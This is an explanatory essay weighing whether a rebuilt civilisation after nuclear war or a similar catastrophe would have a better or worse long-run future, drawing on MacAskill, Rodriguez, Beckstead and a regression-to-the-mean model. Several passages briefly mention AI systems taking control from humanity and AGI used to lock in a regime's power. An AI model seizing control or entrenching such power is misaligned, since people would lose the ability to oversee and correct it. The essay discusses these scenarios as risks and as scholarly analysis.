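# Would preventing a civilisational catastrophe make the long-run future better or worse?

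## Background: catastrophes short of extinction and the long-run future

A sub-extinction catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, or destroys much of its technology, but leaves survivors. A full-scale nuclear war or a pandemic from an engineered virus could be one. Most discussion of such events is about the deaths. A smaller literature, mostly by philosophers and by researchers who advise charitable funders, also covers what happens to civilisation over the thousands or millions of years afterwards. Survivors may rebuild civilisation, possibly in a different form.

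Suppose two countries are racing to develop an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person. The country that is behind starts a war out of fear, and the war escalates until a large part of the world's nuclear weapons has exploded over cities. Smoke blocks the sunlight, harvests fail across much of the planet, and within a few years fewer than a billion people are alive. The deaths of more than seven billion people are reason enough to prevent the war, but it is less clear how the war would affect people living ten thousand years later. Their world might be much the same as it would have been without the war, it might be crueller and less free, or it might be better.

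"Saved society" means the society that continues if somebody prevents the catastrophe, and "rebuilt society" means the one that eventually emerges if the catastrophe happens and civilisation recovers.

### The view that only extinction matters in the long run

People who worried about the distant future usually thought that a nuclear war with survivors would change it very little. They drew on a 1984 thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much worse, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and only survivors can use that time.

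Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) calculates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would come to about 10^16 lives of normal length, which he regarded as a low estimate of what humanity could lose. He called a risk existential if it threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. An existential catastrophe is therefore extinction or any other permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. A collapse can qualify if civilisation never recovers. But Bostrom argued that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain what would prevent recovery, since one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a total collapse.

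As a rule of thumb, he advised maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't distinguish between a saved society and a rebuilt one if both avoid existential catastrophe.

### Would survivors rebuild?

The philosopher William MacAskill defended an optimistic view of recovery in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He put the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's level of technology at well over 95%, even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people and left about 8 million.

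Few people have examined the question in detail. In its interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced Rodriguez as perhaps the person who has spent the most time on it. Her work addresses survival first, then recovery.

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), considered a scenario much like the war described above, in which 90% of people die and the 800 million survivors face wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter. She thought extinction very unlikely. People would eat stored food, then fish and grow what they could in the cold, for a decade at most, until ordinary farming became possible again. They would also be safer for being scattered, since a drought that killed one group would not affect distant ones.

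Rodriguez illustrated the point with a harsher case, in which only 8 million people survive, in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', and she warned that any correlation would make extinction more likely. A worldwide winter would create such a correlation. If the 8 million were instead in 80 groups of 100,000, the same 99% would give a 45% chance of extinction, though she doubted that groups that large would be so fragile.

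Rodriguez used history to judge whether survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild an industrial economy. People took up farming independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended, about 11,700 years ago, so she expected it to return quickly wherever the climate allowed. Industrialisation has happened only once, so its return is much harder to predict. She guessed roughly that it would take about 10,000 years to arise from farming if history ran again from scratch. But survivors would have a head start, with scrap metal to melt down, engines to copy and books to read. Of the world's 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

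Rodriguez turned these advantages into multipliers and concluded that recovery might be 3 to 90 times faster than civilisation's original development. Her best guess was that it would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate was 1,000 to 33,000. The long survival of the human genus suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 per year, so she put the chance that humanity would recover before a natural disaster wiped it out at 97% to 99.99%.

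The biggest multiplier in that calculation, between 5 and 10, represents institutions and norms such as the scientific method, which Rodriguez expected to outlast the collapse. She called this part very speculative. Without it, the combined multiplier drops to roughly 0.5 to 9, so recovery could even be slower than the first time. A fast recovery therefore depends on much of present-day culture surviving, though this hardly affects whether recovery eventually happens, because even a 30,000-year wait carries only about a 3% risk of natural extinction at the rate she uses. A more worrying problem is that her calculation leaves out man-made dangers during the recovery. Rodriguez has since become somewhat more pessimistic, chiefly because extreme global warming could hamper farming for far longer than a nuclear winter would.

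### Recovered technology and recovered prospects

All these estimates concern technology. A civilisation could regain semiconductors and antibiotics without regaining elections, religious tolerance or much concern for strangers. The chance of recovery therefore depends on both the chance that technology comes back and the chance that, if it does, decent values and political systems come back too.

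Nick Beckstead addressed this gap in August 2015 in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He worked on catastrophic risk at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making programme with close ties to GiveWell. He distinguished level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from level 2 events, which end in human extinction. Beckstead argued for a "dual focus" on both levels, whereas many of his colleagues in the field thought that anyone who cared about the long run should work almost exclusively on level 2.

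Beckstead's argument multiplies the probability of each kind of event by the chance that civilisation then permanently loses its prospects. He thought a level 1 event much more probable than a level 2 event for nearly every risk he knew of, with advanced AI as a possible exception. If a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions is fifty times as likely as one that kills everybody, then a one-in-fifty chance of permanent loss after the smaller pandemic makes the two equally serious for the long run. These figures are only illustrative, as Beckstead offered none of his own, but he said he would guess that the totals for the two levels were "in the same rough ballpark". He also thought full recovery significantly more likely than not, which is consistent with his argument because it needs only a modest chance that recovery fails.

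There may be such a chance partly because nobody knows what has driven the progress of the last few centuries. Beckstead consulted historians and got conflicting answers. David Christian considered industrialisation, in its very broad outlines, close to inevitable for a species that can pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations. Joel Mokyr thought it had required an unusual scientific culture that developed in Europe, without which no country would ever have built digital computers. History doesn't offer a fair test either, because the Black Death, which killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, struck before rapid progress began, and the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed roughly 5% or less. Beckstead compared humanity to an inexperienced person looking after a sapling without knowing how saplings work. That person could cut off 40% of the branches and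 see the sapling live, but would still have no grounds for confidence that it would grow into a great redwood.

He also described some ways a world could recover its technology but still lose its prospects. An authoritarian state might become dominant while open societies were weak, and later technology might make its power permanent. Cultures hostile to equality and toleration might spread worldwide. Less careful people in a more violent world might make irreversible mistakes with dangerous inventions, such as an AI system whose goals conflict with human interests.

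Beckstead considered ways a catastrophe could improve the long-run future and judged that they did not outweigh the dangers. He conceded that this judgement would be hard to justify formally. In the following years, the size of the long-run stakes received more attention than his judgement.

### How the direction came into doubt

Ten years later, in August 2025, MacAskill argued in *Better Futures* that people who care about the long run should try to improve the futures in which humanity survives, as well as making survival more likely. That gave him a reason to care about differences between surviving societies, which Bostrom's rule of thumb ignores. He expected a sub-extinction catastrophe to make the future worse. It might destroy existing democracies, and he thought so many were unlikely to arise a second time. He also expected the culture that followed to be less cooperative and trusting,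 with less impartial concern for others and less openness to new moral ideas.

MacAskill makes these claims in a few sentences near the end of a long series of essays, and gives little evidence for them there. By December 2025 he was more cautious. He still suspected that the effect on the quality of the future could matter as much as the effect on the risk of existential catastrophe, or more, but he now called its direction unclear. He could see how regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one, might make a rebuilt society worse than today's. He still leaned towards that view, but admitted that others had pushed back, that the case was not very strong, and that there were obvious reasons why somebody like him might be biased towards it.

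In March 2026 a critic of both men argued that they had been too confident. After examining each of their reasons, the critic remained mainly uncertain, but thought it quite likely that a civilisation rebuilt after a nuclear winter would keep or recover democracy, and expected its values to be about as good as today's. The critic granted that MacAskill was probably right that the rebuilt world would, in expectation, be less democratic than the present one.

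"In expectation" refers to expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the best future humanity could realistically reach is worth 100, and a rebuilt society has a 90% chance of a future worth 5 and a 10% chance of one worth 60. Its expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60, or 10.5. A saved society certain to reach 10 would have a 90% chance of doing better than the rebuilt one, but a slightly lower expected value. In the same way, a rebuilt world can be more likely than not to be democratic and still have a lower expected level of democracy than a world that is already unusually democratic. The debate is about expected value, so a small chance of a very good or very bad outcome can decide it.

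### Setbacks before and after AGI

The war at the start of this section broke out during a race to build advanced AI. The timing matters because many writers in this debate expect the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, to settle some things for a very long time. A government with tireless and obedient AI systems might never lose power. The values that developers give the first AGI systems might shape everything those systems go on to do. Without some mechanism of this kind, the effects of a bad century after a nuclear war could fade over the next ten thousand years, along with the difference between the saved society and the rebuilt one.

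If a catastrophic war happens before AGI is developed, the survivors' descendants eventually develop it with whatever institutions and ways of thinking they have by then. We then have to compare their attempt with the one the present world would otherwise have made. We know a fair amount about the present world, so we can examine at least that side of the comparison.

A catastrophe could also come after AGI, when a society has developed the technology and survived, but a war or pandemic then destroys so much that people must start again. MacAskill uses the term "catastrophic setback" for a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier. The 100-year threshold is a convention. After AGI, the relevant threshold depends on whether people lose their AI systems and the means of making new ones, and losing ten years of progress could be enough if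 AGI were only five years old. Some disasters might not cause this loss, since a pandemic, for example, cannot infect machines. If the loss is complete, humanity must make the dangerous transition to advanced AI a second time, which brings an additional risk of existential catastrophe that MacAskill calls "Sisyphus risk". Preventing such a catastrophe would save a society that does not exist yet, and we can only guess what it would be like.

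Suppose that humanity avoids existential catastrophe whether or not the setback happens. Is the saved society's future worth more, in expectation, than the rebuilt society's? If so, preventing the setback has a long-run benefit beyond the lives it saves. If the rebuilt society would do better, prevention has a long-run downside to weigh against the lives saved and any reduction in existential risk. The answer may differ between a war next year and a war fifty years after AGI.

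## What the trajectory effect of a prevented catastrophe measures

The long-run value of preventing a civilisational catastrophe depends on four quantities. Vs is the expected value of the saved society's future if no existential catastrophe happens later, and Vr is the expected value of the rebuilt society's future on the same condition. The probability that the saved society later suffers an existential catastrophe is p1, and the probability that the survivors of the civilisational catastrophe or their descendants suffer one is p2. An existential catastrophe destroys nearly all value, so we count any future that contains one as zero.

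With prevention, the future is worth (1 − p1)Vs, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe multiplied by the value of the future in that case. Without prevention, it is worth (1 − p2)Vr. The long-run benefit of prevention is the difference:

(1 − p1)Vs − (1 − p2)Vr

This expression mixes two benefits. The saved society may be more likely to avoid existential catastrophe, and it may also have a better future if it does. To separate them, subtract (1 − p2)Vs and add it back, which leaves the total unchanged:

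(1 − p1)Vs − (1 − p2)Vs + (1 − p2)Vs − (1 − p2)Vr

The first pair of terms shares the factor Vs, and the second pair shares the factor (1 − p2). Collecting them gives:

(p2 − p1)Vs + (1 − p2)(Vs − Vr)

The part before the plus sign is the existential impact, which comes from the change in the probability of existential catastrophe. The part after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from the difference in quality between the two futures. Since 1 − p2 is never negative, the trajectory impact is positive when Vs is larger than Vr and negative when Vr is larger.

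An action's existential impact can be positive while its trajectory impact is negative. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) imagines governments deciding whether to form a strong world government because small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. The world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times through authoritarian control and a loss of cultural and moral diversity. If a surviving future is otherwise worth 100, the existential impact is a gain of 1 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5. Anyone who followed Bostrom's rule of thumb would still form the government, even though the loss is larger than the gain.

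For a society that has already survived the arrival of AGI, p1 is near zero because the most dangerous period is over. If we set p1 to zero, the benefit of preventing a setback is roughly p2Vs + (1 − p2)(Vs − Vr). This is an approximation, since a society that could still suffer a ruinous war probably faces other dangers too. Before AGI, both societies still have to develop it, and p2 could be higher or lower than p1. If a catastrophe made the survivors much more careful, preventing it would have a negative existential impact.

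The total benefit of prevention doesn't depend on how it is split, but the size of each part depends on a convention. MacAskill and Assadi measure an action against a baseline in which nobody acts. If that baseline contains the catastrophe, their formula gives an existential impact of (p2 − p1)Vr and a trajectory impact of (1 − p1)(Vs − Vr). If p1 is zero, p2 is 20%, Vs is 10 and Vr is 5, prevention is worth 6, which the first formula divides into 2 and 4 and MacAskill and Assadi's divides into 1 and 5. The trajectory impact has the same sign under both conventions, so the choice between them doesn't affect which society we conclude has the better future.

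### Surviving, flourishing and failing to recover

The product (1 − p1)Vs has the same form as a model in MacAskill and Trammell's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They multiply "Surviving", the probability of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe, by "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe occurs. Their unit of value is the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In their main illustration, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all existential risk would raise that to 10%. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

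A sub-extinction catastrophe can change both factors at once, so the long-run loss it causes is the difference between two such products. It can also violate the model's simplifying assumption that no action changes humanity's chance of surviving later centuries once it has survived this one. If a war in 2090 forced the survivors' descendants to develop AGI again in 2600, humanity would face the danger from AGI again long after it had survived this century by MacAskill and Trammell's definition. The probabilities p1 and p2 include that danger because they cover all future time.

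Failure to recover is counted in p2. MacAskill and Trammell treat a future as near-worthless if it falls within 0.1 percentage points of zero on their scale. A future in which a few million subsistence farmers live on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable would probably fall within that range, because the best feasible futures may involve settling much of the accessible universe. Vr therefore averages only the futures in which civilisation recovers a worthwhile share of its prospects. Rodriguez's estimates of the chance of recovery help to determine p2 but give little information about Vr.

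The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers a different definition, under which an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. "Large" might mean 90%, though Greaves thinks 50% would also be reasonable. An event can meet this definition before anyone knows how things will turn out. For example, if a global dictatorship takes power and has a 1% chance of being overthrown, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if rebels later succeed.

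Suppose civilisation will almost certainly recover from a nuclear war, but with a future worth only 40% as much in expectation. On Greaves's definition, with the 50% threshold, the war is an existential catastrophe because the rebuilt society is worse. That would erase the distinction between existential and trajectory impact. The two-term formula works only with a definition based on outcomes, in which p2 is the probability that the future actually turns out nearly worthless. Greaves also discusses such a definition and regards it as reasonable.

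### The society that would have been struck

Vs is the expected value of the particular society that the catastrophe would have hit. The value of an average society may be a poor estimate of Vs, because some societies are more prone to catastrophe than others. The economist Philip Trammell made the general point in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) that people who try to prevent the end of civilisation should ask what sort of world they would be saving.

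The difference can be large. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1%, so expected Flourishing is 10%. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. If somebody has just averted a catastrophe, there is therefore a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and expected Flourishing falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Their example concerns existential catastrophes, but setbacks could strike a different selection of societies, perhaps even better-than-average ones.

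A comparison of the saved and rebuilt societies has to separate the changes a catastrophe causes from the evidence it provides about the world. Greaves discusses a similar problem using the example of a dictatorship that has secretly made its power permanent. If the public discovered this, people would rightly become more pessimistic, but the discovery would not have made the future worse. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what an event would bring about (counterfactual imaging) rather than what we should believe on learning that it had happened (conditioning).

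In the same way, news of a nuclear war would show that governments had been reckless, but the war would not have caused their earlier recklessness. If we compared the average world that has a nuclear war with the average world that avoids one, we would blame the war for faults that existed before it. The right comparison is between the same reckless world with and without the war.

### Delay, extinction and short-term harm

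*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes a trajectory as a curve that plots some measure of civilisation, such as its population, over the whole period in which it could exist. The paper distinguishes four classes: trajectories that continue the status quo, those that include a catastrophe, those in which radical new technology transforms civilisation, and those in which civilisation spreads into space. A trajectory can belong to more than one class. After a catastrophe, survivors might remain without industry or even farming, die out later, or recover and settle other planets.

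Baum and colleagues count extinction as one of the possible trajectories. "Trajectory impact" is narrower, because it covers only differences between futures that avoid existential catastrophe. If a drought kills the last survivors before they can rebuild, or if survivors' descendants lose control of an AI system, the loss counts towards existential impact.

A delay alone has almost no trajectory impact. Suppose the rebuilt society follows the saved society's curve exactly, but 3,700 years late, the slow end of Rodriguez's best guess for recovery. If civilisation would otherwise have flourished for a billion years, the delay loses about 0.0004% of the total value. To lose 1%, civilisation would have to forgo all value for ten million years, or a tenth of its value for a hundred million. The curves must therefore differ for a very long time for the trajectory impact to matter beside existential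 risk.

The trajectory effect also excludes the deaths and suffering in the catastrophe itself. MacAskill and Trammell assign everything before 2100 to a near-term component of expected value, and S and F describe only what comes afterwards. In a war that kills seven billion people, nearly all the immediate harm would belong to the near-term component.

### When the two futures can differ

If every surviving civilisation eventually reaches the same state, Vs equals Vr and the trajectory impact is zero. MacAskill and Assadi quote a similar suggestion from Bostrom, that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the optimal path over time. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. A rebuilt society might begin with kings and serfs, but if its people kept learning and correcting their mistakes, it could end up as good as the society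 that was lost.

One argument for convergence is that people gain less from spending more on themselves as they grow richer, since a second mansion adds less than the first. Their wish to do good may not run out in the same way, so in a civilisation with the resources of many star systems, even people with a weak preference for doing good might spend nearly everything on it, whatever their history.

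MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no obvious limit, such as living as long as possible or collecting star systems as people collect stamps. They add that people can be sincere but wrong about what is good, and might spend a galaxy's resources on endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator could also learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.

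These replies show that convergence isn't inevitable, but partial convergence would still shrink the trajectory impact. If there were a 90% chance that both societies would reach the same end whatever their starting points, the expected difference between Vs and Vr would be only a tenth as large as it would otherwise be. The dictator example also includes no estimate of how often a civilisation would fall under such a ruler.

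Futures can also differ in how resources are divided. Groups with different values might divide space among themselves, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. If the groups that use resources well held 40% of space in the saved society's future and 30% in the rebuilt society's, the two futures would differ in value even if no group's values ever changed. MacAskill and Assadi think such divisions make a wide range of intermediate outcomes plausible.

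Vs and Vr can also be equal when the actual futures would be very different. If we have no reason to think that either society would do better, the possible differences cancel out in expectation. A trajectory impact therefore needs more than a lasting difference. According to MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series, the effect must be one that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. He calls this combination persistent path-dependence.

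### Can anything last that long?

An obvious objection is that almost nothing people did 5,000 years ago now makes a predictable difference to how good the world is. Empires, religions and economic systems have risen and fallen throughout recorded history. Some practices do last. Members of many Indian castes have married almost entirely among themselves for thousands of years, and the geneticist David Reich has found that, as a result, groups living side by side in the same village often differ genetically two to three times as much as northern and southern Europeans do. But even several thousand years is a tiny fraction of a million years.

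MacAskill replies that past change need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that a changing process can settle, so his case depends on what causes change and whether advanced technology would remove those causes. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists several, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favour new values.

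AGI could keep a regime's goals from changing when its rulers die. A dominant government that wanted to make a constitution permanent could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, give the AGI control over the police and army, and store copies in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the AGIs in use learned and changed, officials or other AI systems could reload the original to check that the newer versions had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the United States Constitution. The method would work equally well for a cruel constitution. If Stalin had been able to train AGIs to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with them.

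Rulers could also design their successors. Children have never fully inherited their parents' values, which has been a major source of change. But MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose values their makers could choose. A dictator would have little need for surveillance or prisons if every citizen had been designed to love the regime. Moral opinion could also stop changing in a democracy if each generation designed the next to agree with it.

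Other disruptions might become rarer too. A civilisation that had discovered nearly every possible technology would no longer face upheaval from new inventions, and good forecasting would help its leaders avoid mistakes. Rivals would remain a threat unless one power dominated the world or defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence could have this advantage between star systems because they are so far apart. The first groups to settle them might then keep them indefinitely.

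Differences between societies could matter even before AGI arrives, because people who hold power for a short time can use it to gain power that lasts longer. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, until it has the technology to stay in power permanently.

A setback after AGI is less straightforward, because a political order that had stored copies of its AGI in enough places might survive the catastrophe. The rebuilt society would then resemble the one that would have existed without the catastrophe. To have a large trajectory impact, the setback would have to destroy those copies or strike before the order had become permanent. Such a setback is less likely the better AGI is at preserving institutions, although it could still happen in the first years or decades.

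In the blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that any order could last forever. He argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This matters if you expect most of the future's value to come later than that. But a billion years of better or worse government would still make an enormous difference. Bostrom used a future on Earth of about that length to calculate the loss from extinction.

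The mechanisms are all speculative, and nobody has built an institution that can run for even a thousand years without human successors. MacAskill doesn't claim to be confident that such mechanisms will appear. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a loss of control to AI. That would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved, but it would be enough for a difference between the saved and rebuilt societies to matter.

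He also points out that scepticism about lasting effects is a problem for people who worry mainly about AI. If AI systems took control from humanity, they would probably build their own civilisation. Someone who considers this a long-run disaster must think the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. They then can't reject every comparison between two human civilisations simply because the distant future is hard to predict. Two human civilisations may still be harder to rank, since they are likely to resemble each other more.

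### Better by whose values?

Vs and Vr also depend on a moral standard. MacAskill writes as if there is a correct one, but says that readers who reject objective moral facts can usually substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

A rebuilt society might be as thoughtful and peaceful as the saved one but care more about honour and less about individual freedom. A person who judges by their own considered preferences may prefer the saved society because it started from values like theirs. For someone who believes in objective moral facts, that resemblance favours the saved society only if present values are closer to the truth than the survivors' values would be. People in the rebuilt society could make the same argument for their own values.

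Baum and colleagues describe further disagreements about what to measure. Some ethical theories value total welfare, others value average welfare, and others prioritise the worst-off people. A rebuilt society with half as many people, each with a somewhat better life, would have higher average welfare but lower total welfare. Counting animal welfare could also change the result. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and Baum and colleagues think it plausible that factory farming makes the total value of the present world negative. If so, a rebuilt society that never returned to factory farming could be better than a saved society that kept it, even if its people were worse off.

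The standard can even change the sign of the existential impact. MacAskill and Trammell assume, as most writers in this debate do, that Flourishing is positive. Some people who give special weight to suffering fear that Vs is negative, in which case a lower risk of extinction would make the expected future worse.

Slavery and torture are bad by most moral standards, so evidence that a rebuilt society would have more of either would lower Vr. But people who agree on everything that would happen in both societies could still disagree about whether Vs is larger than Vr, because they value population size, the treatment of animals or individual freedom differently.

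## The regression-to-the-mean argument

The main argument that a rebuilt society would be worse than today's relies on regression to the mean, a statistical pattern that Francis Galton first noticed in seeds. *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) describes his experiments with seeds of different sizes. On average, large seeds produced seeds smaller than themselves, and very small seeds produced larger ones.

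Galton wanted to know whether people followed the same pattern, so he offered prizes for family records and obtained the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged the heights of each couple. The population average was 68¼ inches, and children differed from it by only about two-thirds as much as their parents did. If parents were 3 inches above or below the average, their children were typically 2 inches from it in the same direction.

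Galton's explanation was that children take after their remote ancestors as well as their parents, and the average height of a large number of ancestors is ordinary. He compared this to adding a fixed proportion of water to wine, which weakens strong and weak wine by the same fraction. He called the law "even-handed" because it reduces the inheritance of bad qualities as much as that of good ones.

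Regression needs no force pulling families towards the average, though the comparison with wine might suggest one. Stephen Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, points out that tall children also have parents who are, on average, shorter than they are. Galton had himself found that a man's parents typically differed from the average height by only a third as much as he did, and nothing that happened to the son could have affected his parents' height.

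Senn also simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions. The average was close to 90 both times. The 285 people with readings above 95 on the first occasion averaged more than 2 points lower on the second, because some of them had just happened to have a high reading the first time. Other people moved from below 95 to above it, so the spread across the whole group stayed about the same.

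The size of the effect depends on how much luck affected the first result. If students guess every answer on two true-or-false tests of 100 questions, the top scorers on the first will average about 50 on the second. If the scores reflect only knowledge, the top scorers will do just as well again. Most real tests are somewhere in between, and top scorers tend to do worse the second time because their luck changes while their ability stays the same.

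A catastrophe could make people develop advanced technology again under different leaders and after different accidents, and the new accidents might be less fortunate than the old ones. This could happen even if the catastrophe did not make survivors any crueller or less trusting.

### From heights to civilisations

MacAskill credits this worry to his colleague Fin Moorhouse. He states it in only a sentence or two, but the full argument needs four premises:

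1. The present society is better than the average society at its technological level.
2. Part of this advantage is luck.
3. A rebuilt society would not inherit all of the luck.
4. The resulting difference between the two societies would affect the long-run future.

If these claims are true and the two societies don't otherwise differ, the rebuilt society has a worse future in expectation. Vs is then larger than Vr, so preventing the catastrophe has a positive trajectory impact.

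MacAskill is thinking mainly of democracy, and expects "a re-roll of history" to produce less of it at the same technological level.

### A model of structure and luck

A "run" is one passage of a civilisation through the dangerous period in which it develops advanced AI. Suppose we could score each run from 0 to 1 for the quality of the civilisation's institutions and values when it develops AGI. The score has a structural part and a luck part. The structural part is the same in every run because it comes from factors such as human psychology, the Earth's geography and the usual effects of industrial technology. The luck part comes from accidents, such as who won a particular war, and averages zero across all possible runs.

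Suppose that the structural part, and therefore the average score, is 0.30, and that our own society appears to score 0.50. We could easily be wrong about that score, so assume that only half of the apparent advantage is real. Our best estimate of our society's quality is then 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40, of which 0.10 is luck. Let r be the fraction of this luck that a rebuilt society keeps. If r is 0.4, the rebuilt society scores 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34, so the catastrophe has lowered the quality of society by 0.06.

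The drop from 0.50 to 0.40 is not part of the damage. It corrects a mistake in our judgement and would be necessary even if no catastrophe ever happened. Only the drop from 0.40 to 0.34 counts against the catastrophe. In general:

loss = (1 − r) × k × (A − m)

Here A is the apparent quality of our society, m is the average, and k is the share of the apparent gap that is real. The loss is zero if A equals m or if r is 1.

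The value of k depends on how much the true quality of societies varies compared with the size of our errors in judging it. If true quality varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and our errors also have a standard deviation of 0.10, then k is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.5. If our errors are typically twice as large, k falls to 0.2 and the loss falls from 0.06 to 0.024.

This correction assumes that our errors are as likely to make our society look worse as to make it look better. But people learn many of their values from the society they are judging, so they probably tend to rate it too highly. If this bias has added 0.10 to the apparent score, we should subtract that before applying the correction. The apparent score becomes 0.40, our best estimate becomes 0.35, and the loss is only 0.03. If the bias has added 0.20, our society is no better than average, and on this argument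 we should expect no loss.

Now suppose our society appears to score 0.10, which is 0.20 below the average of 0.30. Half of that gap is real, so our best estimate of its quality is 0.20, and the society has had bad luck worth 0.10. A rebuilt society that keeps 0.4 of the bad luck scores 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.26, so the catastrophe has raised the quality of society by 0.06. Anyone who accepts this reasoning when the present looks unusually good must also accept it when the present looks unusually bad. The direction of the effect depends only on whether our society is above or below the average.

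### Average of what?

The right average for this argument is over the other ways history could have gone by the time people reached our level of technology. A rebuilt society would have to regain roughly that level before it could develop AGI, and it would probably also regain whatever political effects cities, schools and long-distance trade tend to have. Averaging over past societies instead would make nearly any modern democracy look exceptional, because most societies in recorded history had kings, serfs or slaves.

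If past societies averaged 0.10, the mistake would triple the estimated loss. Using 0.10 in place of 0.30, while keeping our estimate of 0.40 for the present, would give the rebuilt society a score of 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.22. The loss would be 0.18 instead of 0.06. Most of the increase would come from assuming that the rebuilt society still lacks the effects of modern technology after regaining it.

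Nobody can observe these other histories. Today's roughly 200 countries are not independent examples of how history could have gone, because they trade, fight and copy one another's laws. The main evidence on whether the present is above average comes from historians and political scientists, who can look for signs that modern democracy almost failed to emerge or that wealth made it almost inevitable.

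We could also choose too wide a class. Suppose we averaged over every intelligent species that might develop AGI, and the average was 0.20 because most species were less cooperative than humans. Our society would then be 0.20 above the average instead of 0.10, but half of that advantage would come from human nature, which survivors would keep in full. The rebuilt society would still score 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34. The wider class changes the answer only if we fail to raise r from 0.4 to 0.7 to include the advantage from human nature. Applying r = 0.4 to the whole advantage would give 0.28 and double the loss.

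The same care applies to the present's faults, such as factory farming. A person may think factory farming makes today's world terrible, yet expect nearly every industrial civilisation to adopt it for a time because it makes meat cheap. If so, factory farming belongs to the structural part, and a rebuilt society would adopt it too. Regression to the mean gives a reason to expect improvement only if we treat animals worse than people would in most other histories.

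### Outcomes that would be the same the second time

A commenter named Simon raised a difficulty for this kind of reasoning in a reply to MacAskill's December 2025 essay. After a fair coin lands heads, the next toss still has a 50% chance of tails. Suppose instead that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You would also give heads a 50% chance on the first toss, but once the coin has landed heads, you know that it always will. Simon called the fair coin "chancy" and the trick coin "merely uncertain".

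Simon applied this to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Perhaps alignment is easy for any society that has enough data, and we don't know it yet. If so, a society that had aligned its AI systems once would succeed again after a setback, and repeating the attempt would add no risk.

Democracy may work in the same way. If industrial economies nearly always become democratic, perhaps because they need educated workers who then demand a say in government, a rebuilt society would become democratic too. If democracy spread because certain countries won certain wars, a rebuilt society could easily turn out differently. We have only one history to look at, and it fits both explanations, so our ignorance about what caused democracy is not evidence that it was luck.

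Another commenter replied that many cases involve both chance and uncertainty, because people spread their confidence over many possible levels of chance. For example, suppose we treat every probability from 0 to 1 that an industrial civilisation becomes democratic as equally likely. After we have seen one democratic run, the probability that the next is democratic is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a fair coin and 1 for the trick coin. The blog post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* recommends extrapolating forecasts of catastrophes in a similar way, using "exchangeable" models, in which the order of the results doesn't matter but each result can still change our expectations about the next.

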